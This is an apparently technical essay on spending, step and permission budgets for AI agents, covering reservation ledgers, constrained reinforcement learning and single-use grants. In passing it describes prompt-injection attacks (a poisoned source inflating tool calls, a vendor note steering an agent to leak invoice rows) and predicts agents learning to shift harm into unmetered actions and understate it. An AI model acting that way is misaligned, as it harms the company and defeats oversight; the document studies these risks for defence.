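The $388,000 comes from spending nothing until the last day of the year, when each dollar counts for less than three cents after discounting. An agent could also spend nothing for 100 days and then $273 a day forever. *ACPO* (2023) makes the more general criticism that a discounted cost is a poor proxy for safety because it favours policies that are safe in the short run but not in the long run.

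The choice of step also makes a large difference. If losing the ledgers costs $10,000 after 150 days, a discount factor of 0.99 per day reduces that to about $2,200. If the same factor is applied per tool call and the loss comes 1,000 calls later, it counts as only 43 cents.

*ACPO* recommends the long-run average instead for problems with long-term safety requirements, though it notes that the average is harder to work with. The average treats distant and immediate costs alike, but a single loss of $10,000 approaches zero when divided by an ever larger number of days, and so does any finite number of such losses. An agent could therefore destroy every irreplaceable record the company has and still meet a long-run average limit of zero. *Markov Decision Processes with Long-Term Average Constraints* (2021) also tracks constraint regret, the gap between the cost so far and the amount the limit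 would have allowed. After 100 days and $13,000 of spending, an agent with a limit of $100 a day has a gap of $3,000, which somebody can see and act on.

For an agent that never resets, the company will probably need different periods for different costs. The maintenance agent could have a rolling 24-hour limit on purchases, to give a person time to notice a mistake, and an annual limit that matches the finance department's budget. Its allowance for irreplaceable records should never refill. That lifetime total should be tied to the records rather than to the agent, since otherwise updating the model or emptying its notes file would restore the full allowance.

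## Resource budgets and when the charge is made

A program can use logs and bills to track an agent's use of tokens, tool calls, running time, computing power and money, without anyone judging how harmful an action is. However, the exact amount a call uses is often known only after the call finishes, and how much can be determined beforehand varies by resource.

| Resource | What the ledger counts | What the harness can know before the call |
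|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Requests to tools | The exact number |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | An estimate of the text it will read, and a maximum for what it will write |
| Running time | Minutes on a clock | A maximum, if the harness sets a timeout |
| Compute | Hours of machine use | A maximum, if the machine has a fixed shutdown time |
| Money | The price of all these, plus purchases | A maximum, if every part has one |

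### Resource use as a proxy for harm

The cost in a CMDP can be any number, including token use, and limiting token use does limit the bill. But token use is only a proxy for harm. Suppose each of the maintenance agent's steps costs $0.02. The agent can delete the ledgers in one step, while checking whether any of the 4,000 snapshots is the only copy of something might take 300 steps and cost $6. A $5 budget would then allow the deletion but stop the check before it finished.

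The proxy still has some value because an agent that is stuck in a loop or misled by an attacker can usually do less damage in ten minutes than in ten hours, and a short run gives people a chance to notice the problem. But a limit on calls only caps the total harm at the number of calls multiplied by the most harm one call can do, which is little protection when the agent has access to a shell.

Tight limits can also stop a model before it finishes. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) tested seven models on designing computer hardware and at first allowed each answer 4,096 tokens. Three models hit that cap and returned no usable code on up to 22 of the 60 tasks. When Bhadra repeated the test with 16,384 tokens, one model rose from fifth place to first. The second run came eight days later and used a different program to read the answers, so the cap may not explain the whole change. For an agent, running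 out of tokens halfway through a task can be worse than never starting. If the maintenance agent runs out after it has bought new storage but before it has cancelled the old, the company pays for both.

### Why later turns cost more

A job's spending tends to speed up because the provider charges for reading the agent's growing text again on every turn. OWASP (2026), a community project that publishes lists of software security risks, covers this in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* as "unbounded consumption". SC Media, a security news site, quotes a passage from the document in which the price of a turn rises from roughly $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by the hundredth.

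If the price rises by the same amount each turn, those two figures imply the following bill:

| Turn | Price of that turn | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| 25 | $0.12 | $1.54 |
| 50 | $0.25 | $6.22 |
| 100 | $0.50 | $25.05 |

The second fifty turns cost three times as much as the first fifty, so a limit on the number of calls is a poor substitute for a limit on spending. A hundred calls in one long session cost $25.05, while the same hundred calls in ten sessions of ten turns cost $2.37. Many providers reduce this growth in cost by discounting text the model has recently read. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives Anthropic's price for a reused system prompt as a tenth of the normal rate.

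OWASP adds that each request is too small to trigger a rate limit, but many long or simultaneous sessions can cost hundreds of dollars. By the figures above, ten sessions of a hundred turns would cost that much. OWASP moved the risk from tenth place in its 2025 list to sixth in 2026.

Attackers can also raise costs deliberately, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys ways of making a model generate far more than it needs to. SC Media reports a simulation by the security company Forcepoint in which a research agent read a poisoned source that kept suggesting more topics to look up. With no effective limits, the agent made 500 tool calls, costing $10. With a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow suggestions and an automatic cut-off, it made one call, costing $0.02. The researcher chose both the 500-call stopping point and the price per call, so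 the ratio between the two results means little. Forcepoint had not seen this attack outside the simulation.

### Charging after the call

The simplest ledger works like a bar tab:

1. Check that the agent has spent less than its limit.
2. Send the call.
3. Read the actual cost from the provider's response.
4. Add it to the total.

If an agent has spent $4.90 of a $5.00 limit and its next call may cost up to $0.30, the check passes because $4.90 is less than $5.00, and the total can reach $5.20. If the agent sends ten such calls at once, every check happens before any cost is recorded, so all ten pass and the total can reach $4.90 + 10 × $0.30 = $7.90.

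If B is the limit, n is the largest number of calls in progress at once, and m is the most that one call can cost, the final total stays below B + n × m. This may be acceptable for a company with a $5,000 monthly allowance and calls that never cost more than $0.30, which has little reason to worry about the last call going over the limit. The overrun matters when it could be large compared with the budget, or when a single call can make a large purchase, such as a $60,000 storage contract.

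### Checkpoints between calls

A harness can instead check the ledger at fixed points, such as the end of each step or every few minutes, and decide whether the job should continue. Checkpoints make it convenient to check several resources together, and they let the job stop between steps, when cleanup may be easier.

Periodic checks can't stop overspending between checkpoints. If the harness checks after every fifth call and the total stands at $4.90, five calls of $0.30 can take it to $6.40 before the next check. Checking more often reduces this overrun, but it doesn't help when a single step launches ten such calls, which can take the total from $4.90 to $7.90.

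Many agent frameworks have a cruder checkpoint, a maximum number of steps. This eventually stops an endless loop, but it does not limit the price of each step, which may be hundreds of times higher at the end of a job than at the start, according to OWASP's figures.

### Reservation and settlement

To guarantee that spending stays within the limit, the ledger has to reserve money before the harness sends the call, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card.

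1. Work out an upper bound, r, on the call's cost. For a model call, this is the price of the text going in plus the price of the longest answer the harness will accept.
2. Check whether r still fits, and if it does, reserve it. If it doesn't, refuse the call.
3. Send the call.
4. When the response arrives, replace r with the actual charge and release the difference.

The check in step 2 is

```
spent + reserved + r ≤ B
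```

With $4.90 spent, nothing reserved and r = $0.30, the left side is $5.20, so the ledger rejects the call. It rejects all ten simultaneous calls for the same reason.

| When the charge is made | One call | Five calls in a row | Ten calls at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each call | $5.20 | $5.20 | $7.90 |
| At a checkpoint every five calls | $5.20 | $6.40 | $7.90 |
| By reservation | $4.90 | $4.90 | $4.90 |

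The figures are the highest possible totals, starting from $4.90 with a limit of $5.00 and, in the second row, just after a checkpoint.

Reservation is a practical version of the strictest budget rule, which forbids any step that could cost more than the current balance. It has the same drawback, since the refused call might have cost only $0.08. Settlement recovers some of the loss. Suppose the agent had spent only $4.00 when it sent its ten calls. The ledger would admit three, reserving $0.90, and refuse the rest. If each of the three cost $0.10, settlement would bring the total to $4.30, and two of the refused calls could then go ahead.

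Step 1 can fail if the bound is too low, and step 2 can fail if two calls pass the check before either has made its reservation. Khan's study tests both failures.

### How Khan collected the overruns

Khan first looked for evidence that overruns happen in practice by searching the issue trackers of 21 GitHub projects for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Each project had at least 1,000 stars and either offered some budget setting or had an issue about runaway cost. Khan kept 110 entries that reported a loss, described a specific mechanism or showed a maintainer acknowledging the problem.

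Of these, Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, 28 as gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 as requests for a budget feature, and 5 as borderline. The largest loss by a single user was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days to a loop in the routine that shortens the agent's context in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One framework's monitoring component sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

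The most common mechanisms among the 110 entries were retry loops (27) and spending that the operator could not properly see (22). Growing context accounted for 13 entries, the lack of any budget feature for 12, and agents handing work to other agents for 11.

A second person also labelled the entries, and the two agreed well on whether each was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request (kappa 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed less on the mechanisms, with a kappa of only 0.44. The four labels put 82 of the 110 entries among the bugs, and Khan concedes that the headline count of 63 comes from a separate editorial grouping that nobody can recover from the labels.

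The collection can't show how common overruns are, since Khan chose projects partly because they had complaints about cost. It also can't show how often overruns are prevented. No overrun in the catalogue was stopped before a user paid for it, but a prevented overrun would rarely produce a bug report. A second search, which picked 20 projects by popularity alone, found similar issues in 12 of them, though only one person coded that set, often from the title and first comment.

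### What each protection did

For the main comparison, Khan rebuilt one of the incidents, in which an agent keeps retrying a failed step, and ran it 30 times under each of six protections using Claude Sonnet 4. The limit was 2,000 units, or two cents, since Khan defines a unit as a thousandth of a cent. However, one of the paper's later calculations works only if the unit is a tenth as large.

| Protection | When it acts | Runs over the limit |
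|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, at most 20 steps | Between steps | 30 of 30 |
| CrewAI, at most 5 iterations | Between steps | 30 of 30 |
| AutoGen, at most 4 turns | Between steps | 30 of 30 |
| LangGraph with a cost callback | After each call | 30 of 30 |
| LiteLLM, a gateway that tracks spending | After each call | 30 of 30 |
| Khan's reservation library | Before each call | 0 of 30 |

Khan repeated the test with models from three providers and a limit of 540 units. The step limits did worst on the models that write at length, overshooting the budget by up to 1,395%. The two protections that track money let through one call too many and then stopped, while the reservation library never exceeded the budget.

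These results are less impressive than thirty out of thirty sounds. Khan set the models' randomness to zero, so the runs in each row were nearly identical. He therefore puts more weight on 160 runs with varied randomness, which also produced no overruns. The step limits were not meant to cap dollars, but Khan included them because the catalogue shows people using them that way. The result also doesn't depend on the library. A four-line Python counter using the same estimates performed just as well for a single agent, as did Agent Contracts, another system that refuses calls in advance.

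The library's own contribution concerns concurrent calls. Khan gave three subagents a shared budget of 60 units. Each call was estimated to use 31 units but actually used 23.

- Without a lock, each subagent checked the balance, waited for the model and then recorded its spending. All three passed the check and spent 69 units, in 30 runs out of 30.
- With a lock, which lets only one subagent check and reserve at a time, the first reserved 31. The second needed another 31, and the ledger refused it because 62 is more than 60. No run went over.

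Checking the balance and reserving units have to be one indivisible operation. Estimating the cost in advance is not enough, because every subagent in the version without a lock did compare its estimate with the balance first. The locked version was stricter than necessary. If the second subagent had waited for the first to settle at 23 units, its reservation would have brought the total to 54, and it could have gone ahead.

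Khan wrote the library in Rust, a programming language that can treat a budget as an object with only one owner at a time. Code that lets two subagents spend the same object doesn't compile, which prevents the common mistake of forgetting the lock. Most of the frameworks in the catalogue use Python, which doesn't offer this protection. The protection also doesn't address how to divide a budget among subagents.

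### When the upper bound is wrong

The arithmetic of reservation is simple, but whether it limits real spending depends on Khan's four assumptions: the estimate covers all the text the provider charges for, the provider respects the maximum answer length, it reports usage truthfully, and its prices do not change during the session.

The first mostly requires a generous estimate. Khan's default method estimates the number of tokens from the length of the text in bytes and doubles that estimate for Anthropic's models. Across 5,190 calls, it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. The excess hardly matters when an agent makes one call at a time, since each settlement frees it, but it limits how many calls can run at once. If each call costs $0.05 but reserves $0.30, a $5.00 budget has room for 16 simultaneous calls instead of 100. Asking the provider to count the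 tokens first brings the reservation to within about 10% of the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

The second assumption fails for models that reason at length before answering. According to Khan, providers charge for this hidden reasoning, and the usual cap on answer length doesn't cover it. The hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible text, so a reservation based on the visible answer is no longer an upper bound on the charge. Forcepoint's researcher described exploiting this by asking an ordinary question and also telling the model to question its reasoning from every possible angle. Khan recommends using the provider's limits on reasoning as the main control for such models. Nothing on the customer's side can bypass providers' limits, but they can't cover spending across several providers.

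To see what happens when the third assumption fails, Khan simulated a provider that reports only a fraction of what it charges. Each row covers 1,000 sessions.

| Actual charge compared with the reported one | Sessions over the limit | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 0% |
| 2 times | 666 | 13.9% |
| 5 times | 1,000 | 137.9% |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 354.4% |

The ledger can't detect any of this, because it receives only the reported figures. Comparing the ledger with the provider's actual bill after every three calls reduced the average overrun in the fivefold case to 22.9%. The same problem can arise with an honest provider. Khan cites four reports of missing or wrong usage figures in one framework, and if a user cancels an answer partway, the final count may never arrive.

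The study's author acknowledges that all the workloads were retry loops and that no outside organisation had used the library in production. The case for charging before the call follows from the inequality and doesn't depend on the experiments. The experiments do provide evidence that an easily computed estimate can be high enough, at least for models without hidden reasoning.

### Calls whose outcome is unknown

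Settlement also depends on a response from the provider. Suppose the maintenance agent orders $90 of storage under a daily limit of $100, and the connection drops before the provider confirms. The company may pay $180 if the harness releases the reservation and tries again, or may have no storage if the harness records the $90 as spent and moves on. A limit on running time makes this more likely, because the provider can still complete the order after the harness stops waiting.

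Khan's library keeps the whole reservation when a call fails. This protects the total but doesn't settle whether to order again. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, addresses that question with a runtime that handles each outside effect in three stages:

1. Prepare. The runtime writes the intended action to permanent storage and reserves any limited authority that the action will use up.
2. Dispatch. It sends the request.
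3. Settle. It records the outcome as final or as ambiguous.

If the runtime crashes between dispatch and settlement, the effect's status is "unknown" after the restart. The runtime must not treat the missing response as proof that nothing happened, nor simply resend the request. It may request a receipt from the provider only if someone has supplied a procedure for that service. Otherwise, the effect remains unresolved, and the runtime can flag the task for attention.

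Zhang reports that all 33 tasks in the main test suite passed their safety checks, but presents the results as describing one configuration, not as an estimate for agents in general. Zhang also separates budgets from permissions, so having $100 left doesn't by itself allow an agent to buy anything.

Under the rule for unknown outcomes, the $90 should stay reserved, neither spent nor available, until a receipt or a person shows whether the order succeeded. Until then, the agent has only $10 to work with, even if the order never went through. The reservation should also stay in place past midnight, because releasing it at the daily refill would give the agent $90 that the company may already have spent. If the order turns out to have succeeded, the charge belongs to the day on which the harness sent it.

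## Agents that plan and learn with a remaining budget

A ledger that reserves money before each call can keep the maintenance agent within its limit, but the agent can still use up its money on weak leads and fail at the job. To spend well, it has to consider its remaining balance each time it chooses an action.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) adds the remaining budget to a language-model agent's state, as Sauté did for simulated robots. After every turn, the harness writes the remaining budget into the agent's context, and the agent uses it to choose its next action.

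### Why the best action depends on the balance

Suppose the maintenance agent succeeds only if it finds the owner of a large disk within budget. Searching old support tickets costs $2 and finds the owner 30% of the time. A paid scan of the disk costs $10 and finds the owner 90% of the time. The agent can repeat either one, and each attempt is independent.

| Balance | Chance of success if it searches first | Chance of success if it scans first | Best next action |
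|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 93% | 93% | Search, which is cheaper on average |
| $10 | 83% | 90% | Scan |
| $8 | 76% | Can't afford it | Search |

With $12, the agent can afford both a search and a scan. Searching first costs $9 on average, compared with $10.20 for scanning first. With $10, a failed search would leave too little for a scan, so the agent should scan immediately. With $8, it can afford only a search.

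A model that is shown its balance may still choose poorly. In tests by Lamb and colleagues, an untrained model with 9 billion parameters was shown its balance every turn and still completed only 37% of tasks within a generous budget of 36 steps. Stronger models don't necessarily solve this problem. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five leading models predict at each step how much more budget a task would need. Their ability at the tasks correlated only weakly with their awareness of the budget (r of about 0.35).

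### Planning against a price list

INTENT, the method in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, checks each proposed call against the rest of the agent's plan:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. A second model simulates the rest of the job, assuming that every call gives the agent what it wanted. This shows which calls the agent is planning to make.
3. For each planned call, the system predicts the probability ρ that a single attempt will succeed and estimates the cost as price / ρ, the average cost of retrying until it works.
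4. The system allows the proposed call if the agent can afford it and γ times the total estimate is within the balance, where γ sets how cautious the system is. Otherwise, it blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated plan so that it can think again.

In the disk example, the estimate is $2 / 0.3 = $6.67 for the search and $10 / 0.9 = $11.11 for the scan. With $10 left and γ at 1, INTENT would block the scan, although scanning is the better choice. This happens because the estimate measures the average cost of eventual success rather than the chance of succeeding before the money runs out. A γ of 0.9 or lower would allow the scan.

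The tests used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents answer requests by calling tools from a large public marketplace. Each task had a budget of 50 and a choice of 20 tools, with random prices between 5 and 50 per call.

| Method | Blocks calls over budget | Tasks solved, GPT-4.1 mini | Tasks solved, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | No | 19.1% | 18.1% |
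| Prices and spending in the prompt | No | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| DFSDT, which drops branches over budget | Yes | 44.9% | 57.2% |
| BTP, which gives each tool a quota of calls | Yes | 46.4% | 57.7% |
| BATS, which adjusts the agent's behaviour to its balance | Yes | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | Yes | 63.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini went over budget in 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano in 12.4% when guided only by a prompt. The four methods that block calls never went over, so INTENT differs from the others in how much the agent achieves within the limit. A simpler version of INTENT that simulates one possible future, including failures, solved 58.9% of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 71.4% with GPT-5 nano. It did worse than INTENT partly because one lucky simulation can make an expensive plan look affordable.

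INTENT enforces a hard limit without training a Lagrange multiplier or retraining the agent. It trains only the models that predict the results of the agent's calls. However, the budget covers tool prices and not the tokens used for planning. Planning raised total token use to 1.7 times that of the agent without cost information for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times for GPT-5 nano. The method also depends on knowing every price in advance.

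### Narrowing a search as the budget runs down

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, use the balance to decide how widely an agent should explore. Their system keeps a tree of partly finished lines of reasoning. After each step, the same language model acts as a critic and scores how much the step added. The system then picks a branch to continue, with probability

```
P(branch i) = V_i^(1/r) / Σ_j V_j^(1/r)
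```

V_i is the branch's score, and r is the fraction left of the tool-call or token budget, whichever is closer to running out. Suppose two branches score 0.6 and 0.4. The system picks the higher-scoring one 60% of the time with the full budget, 69% with half left, and 98% with a tenth left.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions that each require several Wikipedia searches. The baseline spent the same budget on independent attempts and took a majority vote. With at most five searches, GPT-OSS-20B gave an exactly correct answer 33.8% of the time using the tree and 19.4% using the vote. With 20 searches, the vote reached 33.4%. For Qwen3-30B, the tree scored 38.6% with five searches, while the vote scored 29.3% with 20.

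In an ablation at ten searches, the budget rule accounted for nearly 8 points of GPT-OSS-20B's improvement. The model scored 26.8% with the vote and did worse, at 21.5%, with a tree that picked branches at random. Adding the critic's scores to the tree raised the result to 30.9%, and adding the budget rule's exponent, 1/r, raised it to 38.8%.

The limit here is also hard, and the method uses no training and no multiplier. If the agent is about to run out of budget without an answer, the system makes it answer from its best branch. Li and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough budget, the agent will produce an answer with any chosen probability below 1. The proof assumes that some path improves the critic's score by at least a minimum amount at every step. It shows only that the critic will accept an answer, which may still be wrong.

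The bound is also very loose. If the best path has three steps, there are ten branches to choose from, the lowest score is half the highest, and the exponent never exceeds 4, the bound guarantees an answer with 95% probability only after more than 2,100 steps. The largest budget in the experiments allowed 20 tool calls.

The method suits reading because the agent can abandon a bad branch without consequences, but abandoning a branch would not restore ledgers that the maintenance agent had already deleted.

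### Minimising cost at a fixed reliability

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the problem with a method, CCPO, that limits errors and minimises the money spent. In each round, a cheap model answers a question and GPT-4o checks the answer. A small neural network then decides whether to accept the cheap model's answer, accept GPT-4o's correction or try another round, up to four in total.

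The network can keep several options open. It follows every action to which it gives a probability of at least κ, and so returns a set of answers. The requirement is that, for at least 90% of questions, this set contains the right answer if any sequence of actions would have produced it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets with a chosen error rate, adjusts κ after each question. A lower κ gives larger sets, so κ should fall after a miss. (The paper's printed formula does the opposite, which looks like a sign error.)

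On 200 test questions from HotpotQA, with LLaMA-2-7B as the cheap model, CCPO spent 6.55 cents and met the requirement for 90.2% of questions. Ordinary CPO spent 4.70 cents but reached only 83.2%. Fitting κ after CPO training raised this to 90.5%, at a cost of 7.84 cents. Using GPT-4o for all the work, including deciding when to stop, cost 827 cents and reached 90.8%.

The reliability requirement holds on average over questions, and the only limit on spending is the four-round maximum. Like CPO, CCPO computes a new Lagrange multiplier in each policy update instead of carrying over a learned one.

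Of the methods here, CCPO's constraint is the most like a limit on harm because it caps how often something bad happens. But Si and colleagues could train it only because they had 1,000 questions with known answers, and nobody has a comparable list of snapshots for which the consequences of deletion are known. Returning a set of possible answers also doesn't work for actions in the world, because an agent can't both delete a snapshot and keep it.

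### Training one agent for many budgets

Lamb and colleagues train the agent itself. They test mainly in AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. Each task comes with one of six budgets, and the agent sees both the total and how much remains. They train separate agents for budgets on steps, tool calls and tokens. A step is one turn, however many calls the agent makes in it.

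The training algorithm is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task eight times with the same budget, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers compared several rewards, or ways of scoring an attempt. In the examples below, an attempt within budget scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The last column shows how far each reward fell short of the best one at each budget, on average, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

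| Reward | Success, 50% over budget | Failure, 50% over budget | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: any overrun scores 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg: any overrun scores −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Sigmoid-Gate: the penalty grows with the overrun | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Rate: a learned price for any overrun, here 0.3 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 7.46 |
| Dual: the learned price plus a charge for size | 0.45 | −0.55 | 2.92 |

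Only Rate and Dual train Lagrange multipliers, with a separate one for each budget so that the agent can't break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. Gate-Neg generally produced the fewest overruns but also lost some successes, perhaps because the agent became too hesitant near the limit. Stopping every training attempt at the budget gave a gap of 7.56 points, more than twice Gate's, which suggests that agents learn something useful from overruns.

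The trained agents also outperformed untrained ones, both on budgets they hadn't seen in training and on a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. Most comparisons used a single training run per method, so small differences between the rewards may be due to chance.

This training only encourages the agent to stay within budget. The learned price has a maximum, and if the agent still overspends too often at that maximum, training cannot increase the penalty further. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict limit still needs a cutoff. The two work well together because the cutoff enforces the limit and the training reduces how often a job reaches it unfinished.

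*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent in a similar way but gradually removes the running balance from the prompt, so that the finished agent needs only the total budget. This simplifies the system, but it would be risky for the maintenance agent, whose ledger already has the correct balance.

### From price lists to harm

It would be convenient if an agent that learned to stay within a token budget also stayed within a budget for harm. The two problems have the same form, since each action uses up some of the budget and the agent has to finish before it runs out. Some skills should be useful for both, such as noticing early that a plan will exceed the budget. If a trusted registry assigned every tool call a harm value in advance, INTENT could use those values in place of prices without any change to the method.

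But there is little evidence of transfer even from one resource to another. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kind of budget and did not report whether an agent trained with a token budget would respect a limit on tool calls. Harm also differs from tokens in ways that affect what the agent learns and whether it can learn at all.

Harm is rarer than overspending. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so if none of the eight attempts goes over budget, the penalty has no effect on that group. If each attempt has an even chance of exceeding a token budget, 99% of groups will contain both overruns and attempts within budget. But if each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of destroying something irreplaceable, fewer than 1% of groups will contain any difference to learn from. Raising the Lagrange multiplier doesn't help the other groups, because it multiplies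 a difference of zero. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies a similar failure in safety training, where the training signal weakens or disappears when the answers in a group don't differ in safety, even if the model still gives unsafe answers.

A designer could make harm more common in training by filling the simulated company with traps, such as unmarked ledgers. The agent would then see many examples of harm, but its average cost in training would no longer estimate its average cost in deployment. It might also learn to recognise the traps rather than the general danger.

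The agent may also learn to shift harm to where the meter doesn't register it. With a budget of ten steps, Lamb and colleagues' trained agents made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 steps. Agents trained only to complete tasks made about one. Grouping calls was within the rules, since the prompt included advice to do so and the budget counted only steps. But the result shows how readily training shifts activity into whatever the budget doesn't count. Under a harm budget, the same kind of training would favour unmetered deletions and understated harm. Token counts are much harder to manipulate because the harness does the counting. Lamb and colleagues didn't test for concealment, so the claim about harm budgets is a prediction based on how the training works.

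Grouping calls can also make an agent less careful. An agent in BabyAI, a grid world that Lamb and colleagues also used, could save turns by planning several moves at once, but it then made them without seeing the results in between. A maintenance agent with a tight step budget would have the same reason to delete 1,000 snapshots in one script rather than delete ten and check what happened.

The most serious difference is in what counts as good behaviour. Lamb and colleagues capped the learned price so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. That is sensible for tokens, since a finished job that used too many is usually worth more than an unfinished one. For lost records, a success over budget should score below a failure within it, as it does under Gate-Neg. Their agents also generally used more steps and tokens when they had a larger budget, which is appropriate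 for computing power. An agent that treated an allowance of two lost records the same way would have learned to use it up, so transferring this habit successfully would make the agent more dangerous.

The case for transfer is therefore strongest where harm can be reliably estimated before the agent acts and the company is willing to let the agent use its budget. The maintenance agent's purchases nearly meet both conditions, but its deletions meet neither.

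### Experiments that train on safety costs

Training directly on harm would avoid the need for transfer, but few experiments from 2025 and 2026 do this for tool-using agents. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains agents in a simulated tool environment to handle malicious requests and malicious tool results, and reports much better resistance to attacks with little loss of useful work. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents on whole runs, with a reward that combines safe tool use, appropriate refusals and other goals. Both approaches put safety into the reward, so neither tests whether an agent can keep a separate harm cost under a limit.

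*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* may be the closest example with a separate limit. Its customer-service agent has a budget for the average compensation it pays, and training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to meet that budget. Overpaying customers hurts the company, but the amount is known as soon as the agent offers it, so this cost is more like a price than like the loss of a ledger.

Work on models that only write text gives some idea of what a harm budget can do. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) used GRPO to train a model that reads images and text, with a limit on the share of harmful answers.

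| Limit on harmful answers | Harmful answers on new prompts | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% | Peaked at 0.98, then fell to zero |
| 10% | 7.6% | Rose to 2.0, then fell to 1.4 |
| 5% | 6.5% | Still rising when training ended |

Tighter limits reduced harm, and the model wrongly refused only 2% to 4% of harmless requests under every limit. But training ended before the model met the strictest limit, and a harm rate of several per cent provides far more examples to learn from than a rare event such as the loss of a company's only ledgers. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many researchers constrain average harm instead of keeping every possible answer below a threshold, which is hard with neural networks.

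*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) formulates safe text generation as a CMDP with learned cost functions, which again requires finding good examples. Robotics is further ahead, partly because a simulator can detect collisions. *Physical AI* describes SafeVLA, a robot-training method that reportedly lowered total safety costs while maintaining task success. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies under a safety budget, using runs generated by a learned world model to avoid real accidents.

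Transfer would be fairly easy to test directly, because the office benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* already counts changes that the user didn't authorise. Researchers could run agents on it before and after training them on step or token budgets, and see whether that number falls. It might well rise for agents trained on step budgets, since they learn to do more before looking at the results.

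## Permission budgets

A company can limit the harm its maintenance agent does, without training the agent, by setting a permission budget that caps how much the agent may do. For example, the budget might let the agent delete at most 50 snapshots a day. A permission budget serves a different purpose from access control or approval.

| Question | Mechanism | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent take this action? | Access control | It may delete snapshots that are over a year old and unclaimed |
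| How much more of it may the agent do? | Permission budget | 20 more deletions today, out of 50 |
| Who may raise the limit? | Approval | The storage manager |

An access check evaluates one request at a time. In the earlier example, each old snapshot had a 1% chance of being the only copy of something valuable, and a careful administrator might accept that risk for any one of them. The check approves the thousandth deletion just as it approved the first, although by then the company has probably lost about ten irreplaceable files. With a limit of 50 deletions a day, the expected loss before somebody reads the morning log is half a file.

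In Zhang's runtime, an operation must fall within the current task's limits and have a capability (a grant of particular rights over a particular resource), approval from a policy or a person, and enough budget. None of these requirements can substitute for another, so a manager's approval can't give the agent access to a payroll system for which it has no capability. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a gateway that checks budgets and revocations alongside permissions. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either of two benchmarks, but this result is for all the gateway's checks combined, so it doesn't show how much the budget check contributed.

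Counting actions does not catch every harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and one email would fit within almost any limit. Detecting the problem requires a record of where the file's contents came from.

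Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, prove that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break a fixed set of permissions. Such a program could also solve the halting problem by predicting whether any given program will stop, which is known to be impossible. A permission budget avoids this difficulty because enforcing it requires no prediction. If the limit is fifty deletions, the ledger rejects the fifty-first deletion request when it arrives.

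### Single-use grants that survive a crash

The smallest permission budget is a grant for one action. Systems often implement it as a token, a code that the tool accepts only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. A user confirms one transfer of $500, and the transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new token, and the bank pays another $500, even though the agent used each token only once.

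Their system, CapLease, attaches the allowance to the user's decision rather than to the token. Its ledger identifies an authorisation by the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of uses, and takes each use through three stages:

1. Issue. The ledger creates one record for this action and confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the same record back and no new allowance.
2. Prepare. Just before the call, the ledger marks the use as prepared and gives it a fixed key. This is one indivisible step, so only one of several simultaneous workers can succeed.
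3. Commit. The tool returns a receipt with the same key, and the ledger marks the use as spent.

If the system crashes after stage 2, it finds the prepared use on restart and retries with the same key. A bank that recognises the key returns the original result instead of paying again. If the bank ignores keys, CapLease can still guarantee that it admits the payment only once, but the bank may move the money more than once.

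Xu and colleagues gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes to test how often agents repeat a call. The agent proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, with a rate of 58% after a lost reply and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. A system that tracked only tokens issued a new token every time, while CapLease issued none. A ledger that kept the same records on a server, without sending the agent a description of its grant, did just as well, so the protection comes from the lasting record.

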